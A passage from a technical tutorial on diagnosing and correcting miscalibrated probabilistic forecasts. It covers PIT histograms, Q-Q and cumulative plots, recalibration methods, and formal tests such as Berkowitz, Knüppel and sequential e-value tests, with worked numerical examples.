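| Too low | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.7 | 8.8 | 21.7 |
| Too narrow | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.5 | 19.6 | 6.7 | 19.6 |
| Too wide | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 2.7 | 14.8 | 2.7 |
| Too low and too narrow | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 8.8 | 5.9 | 36.2 |

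A PIT histogram that slopes up to the right suggests that the forecasts are too low, a U shape that they are too narrow, and a hump that they are too wide. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) define the last two cases by the variance of the PIT values. They call a forecast underdispersed if this variance is above 1/12, the variance of a uniform distribution on [0, 1], and overdispersed if it is below.

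Random variation can produce all of these shapes. With 100 correct and independent forecasts and ten bars, each count has the standard deviation of 3 given earlier, so counts between 4 and 16 are unremarkable. About one in four histograms of correct forecasts has at least one bar outside that range. A forecast with σ = 0.9 would put 12.4 values in each end bar on average, which is too close to the expected 10 to distinguish from noise. With 1,000 forecasts, the same fault would put about 124 values in each end bar, compared with 100 for a correct forecast, with a standard deviation of 9.5.

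The number of bars can also change the result of the check. Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, drew two histograms of the same 250 values, with a 95% interval for each bar. Every count lay inside its interval with 20 bars, but at least one fell outside with 50. Each interval is calculated separately, so more bars mean more chances of a false alarm. It is safer to choose the number of bars before looking at the data, and to use few bars when there are few forecasts.

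### The quantile-quantile plot of r

The normal probability plot that Dunn and Smyth used for their leukaemia patients is a quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plot. It plots the i-th smallest of n residuals against the value expected if the forecasts are right, roughly Φ⁻¹((i − 0.5)/n), so the points lie close to the diagonal when they are. In the example with b and σ, the points follow a straight line with intercept b/σ and slope 1/σ, so the plot shows bias and spread separately.

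Curvature means the forecasts have the wrong shape. Marzban, Wang and colleagues describe the main patterns in *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*. If the points curve upwards at both ends, the outcomes are more skewed to the right than the forecasts. If they turn down on the left and up on the right, the outcomes have heavier tails than the forecasts.

The Q-Q plot can correct a mistaken reading of the histogram. Suppose a forecaster always forecasts a standard normal distribution, but the outcomes follow a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, rescaled to have variance 1. Of 1,000 PIT values, about 80 will fall in each end bar and 122 in each of the two middle bars. That hump suggests that the forecasts are too wide. Yet about 12 outcomes will lie beyond ±3, compared with about 3 expected under the forecasts. The Q-Q plot shows these outcomes as individual points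 far from the line, whereas the histogram counts them in the end bars, which still hold fewer values than expected.

The end points are also the noisiest. The largest of 100 standard normal residuals has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.43, while their median has a standard deviation of 0.13. Neighbouring points tend to move together, so even a smooth bend at the end of the line may be due to chance.

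Small errors in spread are hard to see on a Q-Q plot. With σ = 0.9, the line rises at 48 degrees instead of 45. *Graphics for Assessing Goodness of Fit* describes a variant called the worm plot, which subtracts the expected value from each sorted residual. A correct forecast then gives a horizontal line, and σ = 0.9 gives a slope of 0.11, which is easier to see because the vertical axis can cover a much smaller range.

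### The cumulative plot with simultaneous bands

A cumulative plot avoids bars by showing, for every p between 0 and 1, the fraction of PIT values at or below p, which should be close to p. Subtracting p from this fraction gives a difference plot, whose curve stays near zero when the forecast is correct. The curve rises where PIT values are denser than they should be and falls where they are sparser.

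If forecasts are too low, the curve sags below zero. With b = 0.5 and σ = 1, only 40% of PIT values are at or below 0.6, so the curve is at about −0.2 there. If forecasts are too narrow, the curve is above zero on the left and below it on the right. Forecasts that are too wide produce the reverse pattern. A sagging curve indicates bias, unlike a U-shaped histogram, which usually indicates too little spread.

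The plot needs bands that show how far the curve might stray by chance if the forecast is correct. At any single p, the number of PIT values at or below p then has a binomial distribution. For 100 values and p = 0.5, a 95% interval runs from 40 to 60. But the curve is compared with such intervals at many values of p, so it leaves at least one of them more than 5% of the time, even when the forecast is correct.

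Säilynoja and colleagues therefore widen all the intervals together. They simulate many samples of uniform values and find, for each sample, the point where its curve is least probable. They then set the width so that 95% of the simulated curves stay inside every interval. A faster method calculates the probability of staying inside point by point along the curve. For 250 values, this took 0.6 seconds on a 2015 laptop, compared with 10 seconds for 10,000 simulations.

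In one example, 250 outcomes came from a normal distribution with mean 0.25 and variance 1, while the forecast was standard normal. The resulting slope was only somewhat visible in a 50-bar histogram, but the difference plot sagged clearly. The Q-Q plot is still better for the far tails.

The bands assume independent PIT values, but leave-one-out values are dependent, as the factory example showed, and can stay inside the bands too often. In *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues recommend a cumulative plot of leave-one-out values and the tests by Tesso and Vehtari, which allow for the dependence. They add that analysts often need checks against individual predictors as well as these overall checks.

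### Plotting r against time, the prediction and covariates

The plots described so far pool all the forecasts, regardless of when or under what conditions each was made. A plot of r against time can show a drift that pooling hides. For example, if r averages −0.5 in the first half of a year and +0.5 in the second, the pooled average is zero. A plot of r against the predicted value can show that high forecasts are too high and low ones too low. A plot against a covariate, such as temperature or location, can show that the model uses it wrongly or leaves it out.

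*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) gives two real examples of errors that vary with the prediction. It examines large models that researchers train on many time series and then apply to new ones without further training. When one of them, Moirai-Small, predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When another, Chronos-T5-Small, predicted traffic congestion, 29% of speeds, rather than the expected 10%, were above its 90% quantile. Both models made their extreme forecasts too extreme. The errors had the opposite sign at the other end of the range, so the overall coverage looked good.

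The time order also affects how much noise to expect. Marzban and colleagues simulated forecasts and observations from the same distribution, with a correlation of 0.7 between each value and the next. One of the histograms sloped so clearly that an analyst would have diagnosed a bias. With this much correlation, the average of 100 residuals is only as precise as the average of about 18 independent ones. For real forecasts of temperature and wind speed, Marzban and colleagues estimated the noise by resampling whole seasons instead of single cases, which preserves the correlation within each season.

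One plot to avoid is r against the outcome. Suppose the true mean varies from day to day with variance 1, outcomes vary around it with variance 1, and the forecaster states the correct distribution every day. The residual is the outcome minus the mean, so high outcomes tend to come with high residuals. Their correlation is 0.71, and the plot slopes steeply even though the forecasts are perfect. r is uncorrelated with the predicted mean, because the forecaster knows that mean beforehand.

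### A U shape from opposite biases

Meteorologists usually plot a version of the PIT histogram called a rank histogram, which shows how often the outcome takes each rank among the simulated forecasts. In *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, Hamill (2001) warned that a U shape can indicate too little spread or conditional bias, which is bias that depends on the circumstances.

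For example, suppose temperatures vary around their true mean with standard deviation 1, and the forecaster always states that spread correctly. In summer the stated mean is 1 degree too high, and in winter it is 1 degree too low. The residuals are then normal with mean −1 in summer and +1 in winter, and have variance 1 in each season. If half the forecasts are for each season, the pooled residuals have mean 0 and variance 1 + 1 = 2. An overconfident forecaster with no bias and σ = 0.71 would produce the same mean and variance. Their histograms are nearly the same too:

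| Average count per bar, out of 100 | Bars 1 and 10 | Bars 2 and 9 | Bars 3 and 8 | Bars 4 and 7 | Bars 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right spread, opposite biases | 20.0 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| No bias, too narrow | 18.2 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 7.1 |

The differences are smaller than the sampling noise. The PIT values have a variance of about 0.12 in both cases, well above 1/12, so both forecasters are underdispersed by Gneiting and Ranjan's definition.

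In separate histograms for the two seasons, 39% of the summer PIT values fall in the lowest bar and 1% in the highest, and in winter these percentages are reversed. The residuals have a standard deviation of 1 within each season, so the forecaster should shift the forecast means and keep the spread unchanged.

This diagnosis depends on knowing what separates the two groups. If nothing known in advance distinguished them, outcomes would vary around the stated means with variance 2, and the best available correction would be a wider forecast. Before widening the forecast, an analyst should plot r against every variable that might explain the spread, such as season, hour, location and the predicted value. With many small groups, however, a few will look biased by chance, because the average of ten independent residuals has a standard error of 0.32 even if the forecasts are right.

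Errors in the observations can also create a U shape, and Hamill advises analysts to account for them. If a forecast gives the correct normal distribution for the true temperature, with standard deviation 1, and the thermometer has a random error with standard deviation 0.5, the residuals have variance 1.25 rather than 1 because they include the thermometer's error.

### Scaling the width

If the residuals are centred on zero but too spread out, the simplest correction is to multiply the width of the next forecast by their root mean square,

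k = √(average of r²).

In the example with b = 0, k is about 1/σ, so the corrected standard deviation, σ × k, is about 1. Bias inflates k. With b = 0.5 and σ = 1, k is 1.12, and the correction would widen a forecast that is too low but already has the right spread. The analyst should therefore remove any bias first.

For a skewed forecast, "multiplying the width" can mean two things. Suppose a workshop forecasts repair times with a log-normal distribution that has a median of 10 days and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. Actual repair times are also log-normal with the same median, but their standard deviation on the log scale is 0.75. The residuals are then exactly normal with standard deviation 1.5, so k = 1.5.

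One option is to stretch the distribution so that every repair time ends up 1.5 times as far from the median of 10 days. The other is to correct the forecast on the normal scale by replacing F(y) with Φ(Φ⁻¹(F(y))/k), which divides every residual by k = 1.5. The new 95th percentile is then the old 99.3rd, because 1.5 × 1.645 = 2.47 and Φ(2.47) = 0.993.

| | 5th percentile (days) | Repairs below it | 95th percentile (days) | Repairs above it |
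|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 4.4 | 13.6% | 22.8 | 13.6% |
| Stretched in days | 1.6 | 0.7% | 29.1 | 7.7% |
| Scaled on the normal scale | 2.9 | 5.0% | 34.3 | 5.0% |

Stretching the forecast in days also gives a 1.4% chance of a negative repair time. Rescaling on the normal scale is exact here, but it relies on the far tail of the original forecast, which may be a guess.

Width scaling doesn't fix a forecast with the wrong shape. The second workshop from earlier stated normal forecasts for exponential repair times. Its k is 1, so the correction changes nothing.

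The method also assumes that every forecast needs the same factor. Its advantage is that it estimates only one number. If the corrected residuals are roughly normal and independent, the relative error in k is about 1/√(2n), which is 10% with 50 past forecasts and 2% with 1,000.

### Passing the forecast through past PIT values

A more flexible correction changes the shape as well. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, introduced it to machine learning:

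1. Compute the PIT values for a calibration set, a group of past outcomes kept out of the model fitting.
2. For each p, let R(p) be the fraction of these PIT values at or below p.
3. Replace the next forecast, F(y), with R(F(y)).

For example, if only 80 of 100 past outcomes fell below the stated 95% quantiles, the method relabels the next 95% quantile as an 80% quantile. With unlimited data, R is the distribution function of the PIT value U, so R(U) is uniform for the same reason that F(Y) is uniform when the forecast is right.

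Kuleshov and colleagues recommend fitting R by isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the data. The regression changes the fractions in step 2 little, because they never decrease.

The correction works on the second workshop's forecast, which gives a repair of more than 30 days a probability of 2.3%. About 5% of past PIT values lie above 0.977, so the recalibrated probability is about 5%. The chance of a negative repair time falls from 16% to zero, because no past PIT value is that low. With enough data, R(F(y)) approaches the true exponential distribution. The same method would also correct the log-normal forecast.

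This correction works only if every forecast has the same fault. Suppose the workshop issued correct exponential forecasts half the time and the faulty normal ones otherwise. Only 5% of the pooled PIT values would lie below 0.1, so the single map would wrongly relabel the accurate 10% quantile of the exponential forecasts as a 5% quantile, while only partly correcting the normal forecasts.

Recalibration also needs more data than width scaling, especially in the tails. The following ranges show one standard error either side, for a case where both methods are valid and the analyst has 50 past forecasts:

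| Intended upper-tail probability | Actual probability after width scaling | Actual probability after PIT recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% to 6.9% | 1.9% to 8.1% |
| 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% | 0% to 2.4% |

An analyst needs about 1,000 past forecasts to have ten outcomes in the top 1%. The plain fractions give zero probability to any outcome whose PIT value exceeds the largest past one. With 50 past forecasts, the next PIT value has a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding it, even if nothing has changed. As with simulated draws, the analyst can reserve some probability for the region beyond the largest value, so that the recalibrated forecast doesn't rule out such outcomes.

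The recalibrated density can look strange as well, because it equals the original density multiplied by the height of the PIT histogram. With 100 past forecasts and ten bars, each multiplier has a standard error of about 0.3. Meteorologists had this problem in the 1990s, when they used rank histograms to correct ensembles. *A few slides on forecast bias* shows a temperature forecast with a probability of 0.07 between −1 and 3 degrees and 0.19 between 3 and 5 degrees, so the average density is more than five times as high in the second range. According to the slides, the method demonstrably improved skill, but fitted parametric distributions were just as skilful.

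A smoother choice for R is the distribution function of a beta distribution. Its two parameters can tilt the forecast and make it wider or narrower. Gneiting and Ranjan studied this mainly as a way to combine several forecasts, but they note that it can also adjust a single one. The beta curve needs less data than the raw fractions but can't reproduce every shape.

Whichever method the analyst uses, the corrected forecasts need checking on new outcomes. On the calibration set, the correction turns n distinct PIT values into 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. Their histogram is therefore flat, however badly the correction will perform later.

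### How recalibration performs in practice

Kuleshov and colleagues tested their method on eight datasets with between 194 and 8,192 cases. They measured calibration error using the squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies. Recalibration reduced the error of a Bayesian neural network on all eight datasets, for example from 0.183 to 0.024 on stock data. For Bayesian linear regression, it reduced the error on six datasets and slightly increased it on the other two. Their guarantee requires independent cases from an unchanging source, and forecasts made over time often don't meet that condition.

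*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* reports a harder test, with 14 models and 42 dataset configurations. For most datasets, the researchers estimated R from the earliest 20% of the forecasts in each series and applied it to the later ones. They compared stated and observed frequencies at nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, in three ways:

| How the error was measured | Change after recalibration |
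|---|---|
| All forecast horizons pooled | −37% |
| Each horizon separately, then averaged | −19% |
| Each horizon separately, allowing for the predicted value | −15% |

Some gains were large. On one set of daily traffic data, recalibration raised the share of outcomes inside the 90% intervals of a model called Chronos-2 from 77% to 91%. But the average error by horizon fell in only 62% of the combinations of model and dataset. The largest gains came where the original error was worst.

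When the researchers drew the calibration forecasts at random from the whole period, the pooled error fell by 67% instead of 37%. Forecasters can't do this in practice because it requires future outcomes. The difference probably arose because the models' errors changed over time, so a map learned from early forecasts was partly out of date.

The gains in the lower rows of the table are smaller because each correction applies the same map to every forecast. The corrections fail in the summer and winter example for the same reason, as they cannot raise the winter forecasts while lowering the summer ones. After either width scaling or PIT recalibration, the pooled histogram in that example is flat or nearly so, but 84% of winter outcomes still fall above the stated median because both corrections leave the median where it was.

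The study proves a general version of this limit for forecasts at several horizons. The error averaged over horizons minus the pooled error is the amount that pooling hides, and no single map can reduce the average error below half that amount. A separate map for each horizon would avoid the limit, but each map would have less data.

*Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) notes that a map fitted to all the PIT values may also fail to calibrate the range of outcomes that matters to the user, such as dangerously high values. It focuses on correcting the forecast above a chosen threshold. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) proposes another correction that targets particular outcomes. Extreme outcomes are rare, so such corrections face the shortage of tail data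 described above.

The two basic corrections can also be used together. *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators* (2026) adjusts the centre and width of simulated forecasts and recalibrates their randomised PIT values. This combination is sensible because a shift and a scale factor can be estimated from little data, and they leave less for the more flexible recalibration map to correct.

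In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) applied four correction methods, including isotonic recalibration and a form of width scaling, to neural-network forecasts for 16 real datasets. Measures of coverage and proper scores, which reward calibration and sharpness together, often gave conflicting results on whether the same correction had helped. A flatter PIT histogram is therefore weak evidence for a method designed to flatten it, and the analyst should also compare a proper score before and after the correction. One measure that Wibbeke and colleagues recommend groups forecasts by their stated standard deviation and compares it with the actual size of the errors in each group.

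Replacing the model's distribution is sometimes better than correcting its output. In *Automatic Miscalibration Diagnosis*, Podsztavek, Jordan and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate, from a PIT histogram, how outcomes were distributed relative to a standard normal forecast. The estimate is in effect a smoothed histogram of r. For a protein dataset, it suggested that the outcomes were skewed to the right while the forecasts were normal. They then trained a model whose forecasts were mixtures of five normal distributions. Its continuous ranked probability score, a proper score for which lower is better, was 1.94, compared with 2.34 for the normal model. For power-plant data, where the original histogram was already nearly flat, the score improved only from 2.18 to 2.09.

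## Formal tests and how many forecasts they need

An analyst reading a plot has to judge by eye whether a slope or bulge is larger than chance would produce. A formal test fixes the false-alarm rate in advance, usually at 5%. Its power, the chance that it detects a real fault, depends on the size of the fault, the number of forecasts and how well the test suits that kind of fault.

### Uniform and independent

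If one-step forecasts made in sequence are right, their PIT values are independent and uniform. Diebold and colleagues used simulated data to show why an analyst should check both properties. They generated 8,000 daily returns from a GARCH model, in which a large movement raises the variance on the following days, and drew the random shocks from a heavy-tailed Student t distribution. They estimated models on the first 4,000 days and checked four kinds of forecast on the rest.

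| Forecast | Histogram of PIT values | Correlation over time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal every day | Too many values in the middle and at both ends | Strong in the squares |
| Long-run distribution of returns every day | Almost flat | Strong in the squares |
| GARCH model with normal shocks | Small hump and small peaks at the ends | None visible |
| GARCH model with Student t shocks (correct) | Flat | None visible |

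The long-run distribution passes any uniformity check because it is right on average over all days. But it is too narrow in turbulent weeks and too wide in calm ones, so PIT values near 0 and 1 cluster.

Diebold and colleagues look for such clusters with correlograms, which plot the correlation between values one day apart, two days apart and so on. They plot one each for u minus its average and for the square, cube and fourth power of that difference. Correlation in the difference suggests that the forecasts miss predictable changes in the mean, and correlation in its square suggests that they miss changes in spread. In *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, an earlier version of the paper, Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1997) warn that this match is not exact, because a forecast with the right variance every day but the wrong shape can also leave dependent PIT values.

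If the values are independent, about 95% of the correlations fall within ±1.96/√n. That is ±0.03 for 4,000 forecasts but ±0.28 for 50, so a short record can reveal only strong dependence.

### Three tests of uniformity

The standard tests measure the distance between the observed PIT values and a uniform distribution in different ways.

- **Chi-squared.** The analyst divides the PIT values into k equal bars and adds up (observed − expected)²/expected. With ten bars, a total above 16.9 rejects at the 5% level. If 100 forecasts put 20 values in each end bar and 7.5 on average in each of the others, the total is at least 25.
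- **Kolmogorov–Smirnov.** The statistic is the largest gap, over all p, between p and the fraction of PIT values at or below p. The 5% cut-off is about 1.36/√n, or 0.19 for 50 forecasts and 0.043 for 1,000.
- **Anderson–Darling.** The statistic is n times the integral of the squared gap divided by p(1 − p), and the 5% cut-off is 2.49. The division gives a gap at p = 0.01 about 25 times as much weight as the same gap at p = 0.5.

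The chi-squared test ignores the order of the bars, so a steady slope counts no more than the same deviations in a random order. Its power also depends on where the bars begin and end, because if the true and forecast densities cross inside a bar, the surplus on one side of the crossing offsets the shortage on the other. In *The properties of some goodness-of-fit tests*, Boero, Smith and Wallis (2002) found that versions of the test that target skewness and heavy tails can have low power with bars of equal width.

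The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is weak in the tails because the gap between the empirical and uniform distribution functions is always zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and is usually small nearby. The Anderson–Darling test corrects for this, but its statistic is infinite if any PIT value is exactly 0 or 1.

Diebold and colleagues mention an even simpler test in the 1997 paper. If u is uniform, −2 log u has a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, so its sum over n independent forecasts has a chi-squared distribution with 2n. The same holds for 1 − u. For the workshop's exponential forecasts with mean 10 days, −2 log(1 − u) is y/5, so this version only compares the total repair time with the forecast total and doesn't check whether the individual times are spread out correctly.

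All these cut-offs assume independent PIT values, so a rejection may come from dependence rather than a lack of uniformity. This is one reason Diebold and colleagues prefer plots.

### The Berkowitz test

Berkowitz (1999), in *Evaluating the Forecasts of Risk Models*, argued that the existing methods for checking whole distributions did not suit the sample sizes that are typically available. The alternative, which appeared as a journal article in 2001, uses the PIT residuals r and aims for good power with as few as 100 forecasts. It fits the model

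rₜ = μ + ρrₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where the εₜ are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance σ². If the forecasts are right, μ = 0, σ = 1 and ρ = 0. Let L(μ, σ, ρ) be the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the model gives to the observed residuals. The test statistic is

LR = 2[L(μ̂, σ̂, ρ̂) − L(0, 1, 0)],

where the hats mark the best-fitting values. For right forecasts it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and the 5% cut-off is 7.81.

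If the analyst assumes independence and tests only the mean and variance, the statistic becomes

LR = n(r̄² + v − 1 − ln v),

where r̄ is the average residual and v is the variance, calculated with divisor n. The cut-off is then 5.99. With 50 forecasts, an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.25, v is 1.56 and LR is 5.8, which just fails to reject.

Mitchell and Hall (2005), in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC*, relate this statistic to the Kullback–Leibler information criterion, the average log-ratio of the true density to the forecast density. In the example, LR/(2n) is 0.058, so the forecast density at the outcomes is about 6% lower, on a geometric average, than it would be with the corrected spread.

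The test compares one normal model with another, so it does not check the shape of the distribution. When applied to the second workshop's normal forecasts of exponential repair times, the version for the mean and variance rejects only about 27% of the time in large samples, and more data do not raise that rate. Ghalanos's software guide, *BerkowitzTest*, therefore reports a separate test of normality alongside it. *Evaluating Risk Models with Likelihood Ratio Tests* describes three cases from risk management in which likelihood-ratio tests miss incorrect forecasts, and recommends adding other diagnostic tests.

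The dependence term is similarly limited. In the simulation by Diebold and colleagues, always using the long-run distribution as the forecast gives residuals with mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation from day to day. All three parameters have the right values, even though the forecast is wrong nearly every day. *A Likelihood Ratio and Markov Chain-Based Method to Evaluate Density Forecasting (2019)* proposes a test that doesn't require specifying how the residuals depend on their past, and reports very high power against both dependence and wrong distributions.

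### The power of a test on spread alone

Suppose an analyst suspects overconfidence and has 50 independent normal forecasts. The simplest test is to add up the squared residuals. If the forecasts are right, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 50 degrees of freedom and exceeds 67.5 only 5% of the time.

Suppose outcomes are spread 1.25 times as widely as the forecasts state. Each residual then has standard deviation 1.25, so the sum of their squares is 1.25² = 1.5625 times a chi-squared variable. The test rejects if that variable exceeds 67.5/1.5625 = 43.2, which happens about 74% of the time.

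Smaller faults take many more forecasts to detect. For an 80% chance of detection, the analyst needs about 18 forecasts if outcomes are spread 1.5 times as widely as stated, 60 if the factor is 1.25, and 335 if it is 1.1.

The next table compares tests on the same 50 forecasts, first with this fault and then with the right spread but centres half a standard deviation too low. All the tests have a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, and the figures for the last four are approximate.

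| Test | Outcomes spread 1.25 times too widely | Forecasts too low by 0.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of r², one-sided | 74% | 32% |
| Average of r, two-sided | 12% | 94% |
| Berkowitz, mean and variance | 54% | 90% |
| Anderson–Darling | 20% | 90% |
| Chi-squared, ten bars | 20% | 70% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 10% | 80% |

The sum of squares does well against overconfidence because it depends on one number and rejects only when the sum is too large. A two-sided version, which can also detect forecasts that are too wide, detects the overconfidence 65% of the time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has to allow for chance gaps anywhere on the scale. Extra spread of 25% creates a true gap of at most 5.4 percentage points, and the test's cut-off only falls that low with about 640 forecasts.

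Published comparisons have found that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can miss faulty forecasts. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, simulated sets of 360 forecasts, with 5,000 sets for each combination of errors in centre and spread. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was better than their own tests at detecting bias but worse at detecting errors in spread. Gooijer (2007) also found that it had low power, especially for correlated sequences. Neyman's smooth test worked well in samples of typical size. It adds up separate components for features such as bias and spread, and these components also indicate the kind of fault.

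The sum-of-squares test is powerful, but it misses many faults because they leave the average of r² at 1. The second workshop's normal forecasts are one example. Another is a forecaster whose distributions have a standard deviation of 1.25 when the true value is 1, and a mean that is 0.75 too low. The residuals then have mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.8, and 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The Berkowitz test would detect both errors.

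Bias also raises the sum of squares and the factor k used to scale the width, so a rejection alone doesn't prove that the forecasts are too narrow.

### What two predictions can show

A debate on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, concerns the same choice between testing one number and checking the whole distribution. Refsgaard's post *Use Normal Predictions* recommends stating predictions as normal distributions and tracking the root mean square of their standardised residuals. This root mean square is the widening factor k from the previous section. Because the forecasts are normal, z and r are equal.

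Refsgaard used two predictions. One was that Joe Biden would get 54% of the 2020 vote, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and he got 52%. The other was that Denmark would have 15,000 COVID deaths by 2022, with a standard deviation of 5,000, and Refsgaard puts the actual number at 3,200. The residuals are −0.67 and −2.36, so k is 1.73, and Refsgaard concludes that future intervals should be 73% wider.

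SimonM, a commenter who uses the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that the z-scores are "needlessly complicated" and that forecasters can instead record the percentile of each outcome and check whether the percentiles look uniform, as Metaculus does. Refsgaard answers that checking whether squared z-scores average 1 takes less data. Refsgaard converts the two results to percentiles, 0.99 and 0.25, and asks how anyone could use them to adjust the next forecast. (The first should be about 0.01, since deaths were far below the prediction.) SimonM responds that two data points can't justify a correction to three significant figures, and that the means may need changing too.

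SimonM is right about precision. If the residuals are independent and normal with mean 0 and the same standard deviation, the 95% interval for the widening factor runs from about 0.9 to 10.9. The data are therefore compatible with anything from slight underconfidence to extreme overconfidence. Both outcomes were below their predictions, so a habit of predicting too high would also explain them. Refsgaard accepts that the interval is huge, but argues that a forecaster has to leave the means alone and adjust only the spread.

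Refsgaard's argument about the amount of data is stronger. If the means are right and every forecast is too narrow by the same factor, a test of spread needs far fewer forecasts than a general test of uniformity. With a true factor of 1.73, the one-sided test would detect it 81% of the time from ten forecasts. SimonM doubts that all forecasts share the same factor, since errors about an election and an epidemic come from different processes. If the factors differ, k describes only their average for that mixture of questions.

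The advantage comes from testing a single number, not from avoiding percentiles. SimonM points out that anyone with percentiles can convert them to the normal scale. The post itself suggests this conversion for forecasts that aren't normal, and the result is the PIT residual. A forecaster can therefore use SimonM's method to get u, convert it to r, and apply Refsgaard's test to r.

SimonM also advises people with about 20 predictions a year to review each one instead of calculating. That is too pessimistic if the fault is large. With 20 predictions and k = 1.73, the interval would run from 1.3 to 2.5, which is narrow enough to justify wider forecasts but too wide to justify reporting k to two decimal places.

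### Forecasts several steps ahead

Everything so far assumes independent residuals, but forecasts several steps ahead overlap. Knüppel (2011), in *Evaluating the calibration of multi-step-ahead density forecasts using raw moments*, gives the example of an inflation forecast made in January for July and another made in February for August. If inflation in July turns out much higher than forecast, inflation in August probably will too, because the February forecaster could not foresee most of the events that raised prices by July. Consecutive h-step-ahead forecasts share h − 1 periods of unforeseen shocks.

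Suppose a variable changes each month by an independent normal amount, and each month a forecaster gives the correct distribution for its value six months later. Residuals from neighbouring months then have a correlation of 5/6, and the correlation falls to zero for forecasts made six months apart. Sixty monthly forecasts therefore contain about as much information about the average residual as ten independent ones. A 5% test for a zero average that treats the residuals as independent rejects the correct forecasts about 42% of the time.

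Diebold and colleagues suggest splitting the PIT values of h-step-ahead forecasts into h groups. For monthly forecasts made six months ahead, one group contains the forecasts made in months 1, 7, 13 and so on. If the forecasts are right, the values within each group are independent, so the analyst can test each group separately. Testing each group at 5%/6 = 0.83% and rejecting if any group fails (a Bonferroni correction) keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Diebold and colleagues expect little loss of power in finance, where datasets are huge. But 60 monthly forecasts leave ten per group, and each group's test on the sum of r² would detect a 1.25-fold error in spread only about 12% of the time.

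Knüppel's test uses all the forecasts together and corrects for their dependence:

1. Rescale each PIT value to s = √12(u − ½). For right forecasts, s has mean 0 and variance 1, and the averages of s³ and s⁴ tend to 0 and 1.8.
2. Calculate the averages of s, s², s³ and s⁴ over the T forecasts, and subtract the expected values 0, 1, 0 and 1.8. Call the four differences D.
3. Estimate the long-run covariance matrix Ω of the four powers, which also includes covariances between values from different dates.
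4. Calculate T × D′Ω⁻¹D and compare it with a chi-squared distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. The 5% cut-off is 9.49.

Averages like these, which don't subtract an estimated mean, are called raw moments. Positive dependence increases Ω, so the same differences give a smaller statistic. In the six-month example, the variance term for the average of s would be nearly six times as large as for independent forecasts. Knüppel recommends treating the odd and even powers separately, because their long-run covariance is zero when the forecasts are right. This version had more accurate false-alarm rates and more power.

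The test is one case where the normal scale works worse, because the fourth power of r has such a long tail that its average converges slowly. With 200 forecasts and all four powers, tests on r rejected correct forecasts between 13% and 35% of the time, depending on how dependent the forecasts were. The rejection rate of the recommended version, based on s, never went much above 7%, although it was often below 1% with 50 strongly dependent forecasts.

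Economists often use the Berkowitz test at long horizons, leaving ρ free and testing only the mean and variance. Knüppel points out that the test then models dependence wrongly, because the influence of a shared shock stops after h − 1 steps instead of fading gradually. In one simulation of two-step forecasts, the test's false-alarm rate settled at 2.3% as the sample grew. It was still usually the most powerful test for errors in mean or variance. Knüppel's test on all four moments detected more kinds of fault, including a forecast with three peaks whose first four moments matched those of the true distribution.

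Correcting a test cannot make up for information missing from the data. Knüppel simulated 50 forecasts that were off by half a standard deviation, with a correlation of 0.9 between each outcome and the next. The best test detected the error 11% of the time, whereas a simple test of the average detects it 94% of the time when forecasts are independent.

### Checking results as they arrive

Forecasters usually look at the results before the planned end date. Suppose the forecasts are right and an analyst tests ten times, at even intervals, whether r averages zero. If each test uses the 5% level, the chance of at least one false rejection is about 19%. If the checks continue indefinitely, a false rejection is eventually certain.

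Arnold and colleagues avoid this problem with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecasts are right. You can think of it as the payout from a one-unit bet against the forecaster, where the bet has no expected profit if the forecasts are right.

For one-step forecasts, the procedure is as follows:

1. Fit a beta distribution to the past PIT values. It can slope, form a hump or form a U, so it covers bias and errors in spread.
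2. When the next outcome arrives, calculate the height of the fitted density at its PIT value. This is the e-value. Its expected value is 1 for right forecasts, because the area under any density is 1.
3. Multiply it by all the earlier e-values, and reject the forecasts if the product ever reaches 1/α.

A 5% test rejects when the product reaches 20. If the forecasts are correct, Ville's inequality guarantees that this happens with probability at most 5%, however often the analyst looks. Suppose past values suggest a U-shaped beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5. An outcome at the 1st percentile of its forecast then multiplies the product by 3.2, and one at the median multiplies it by 0.64.

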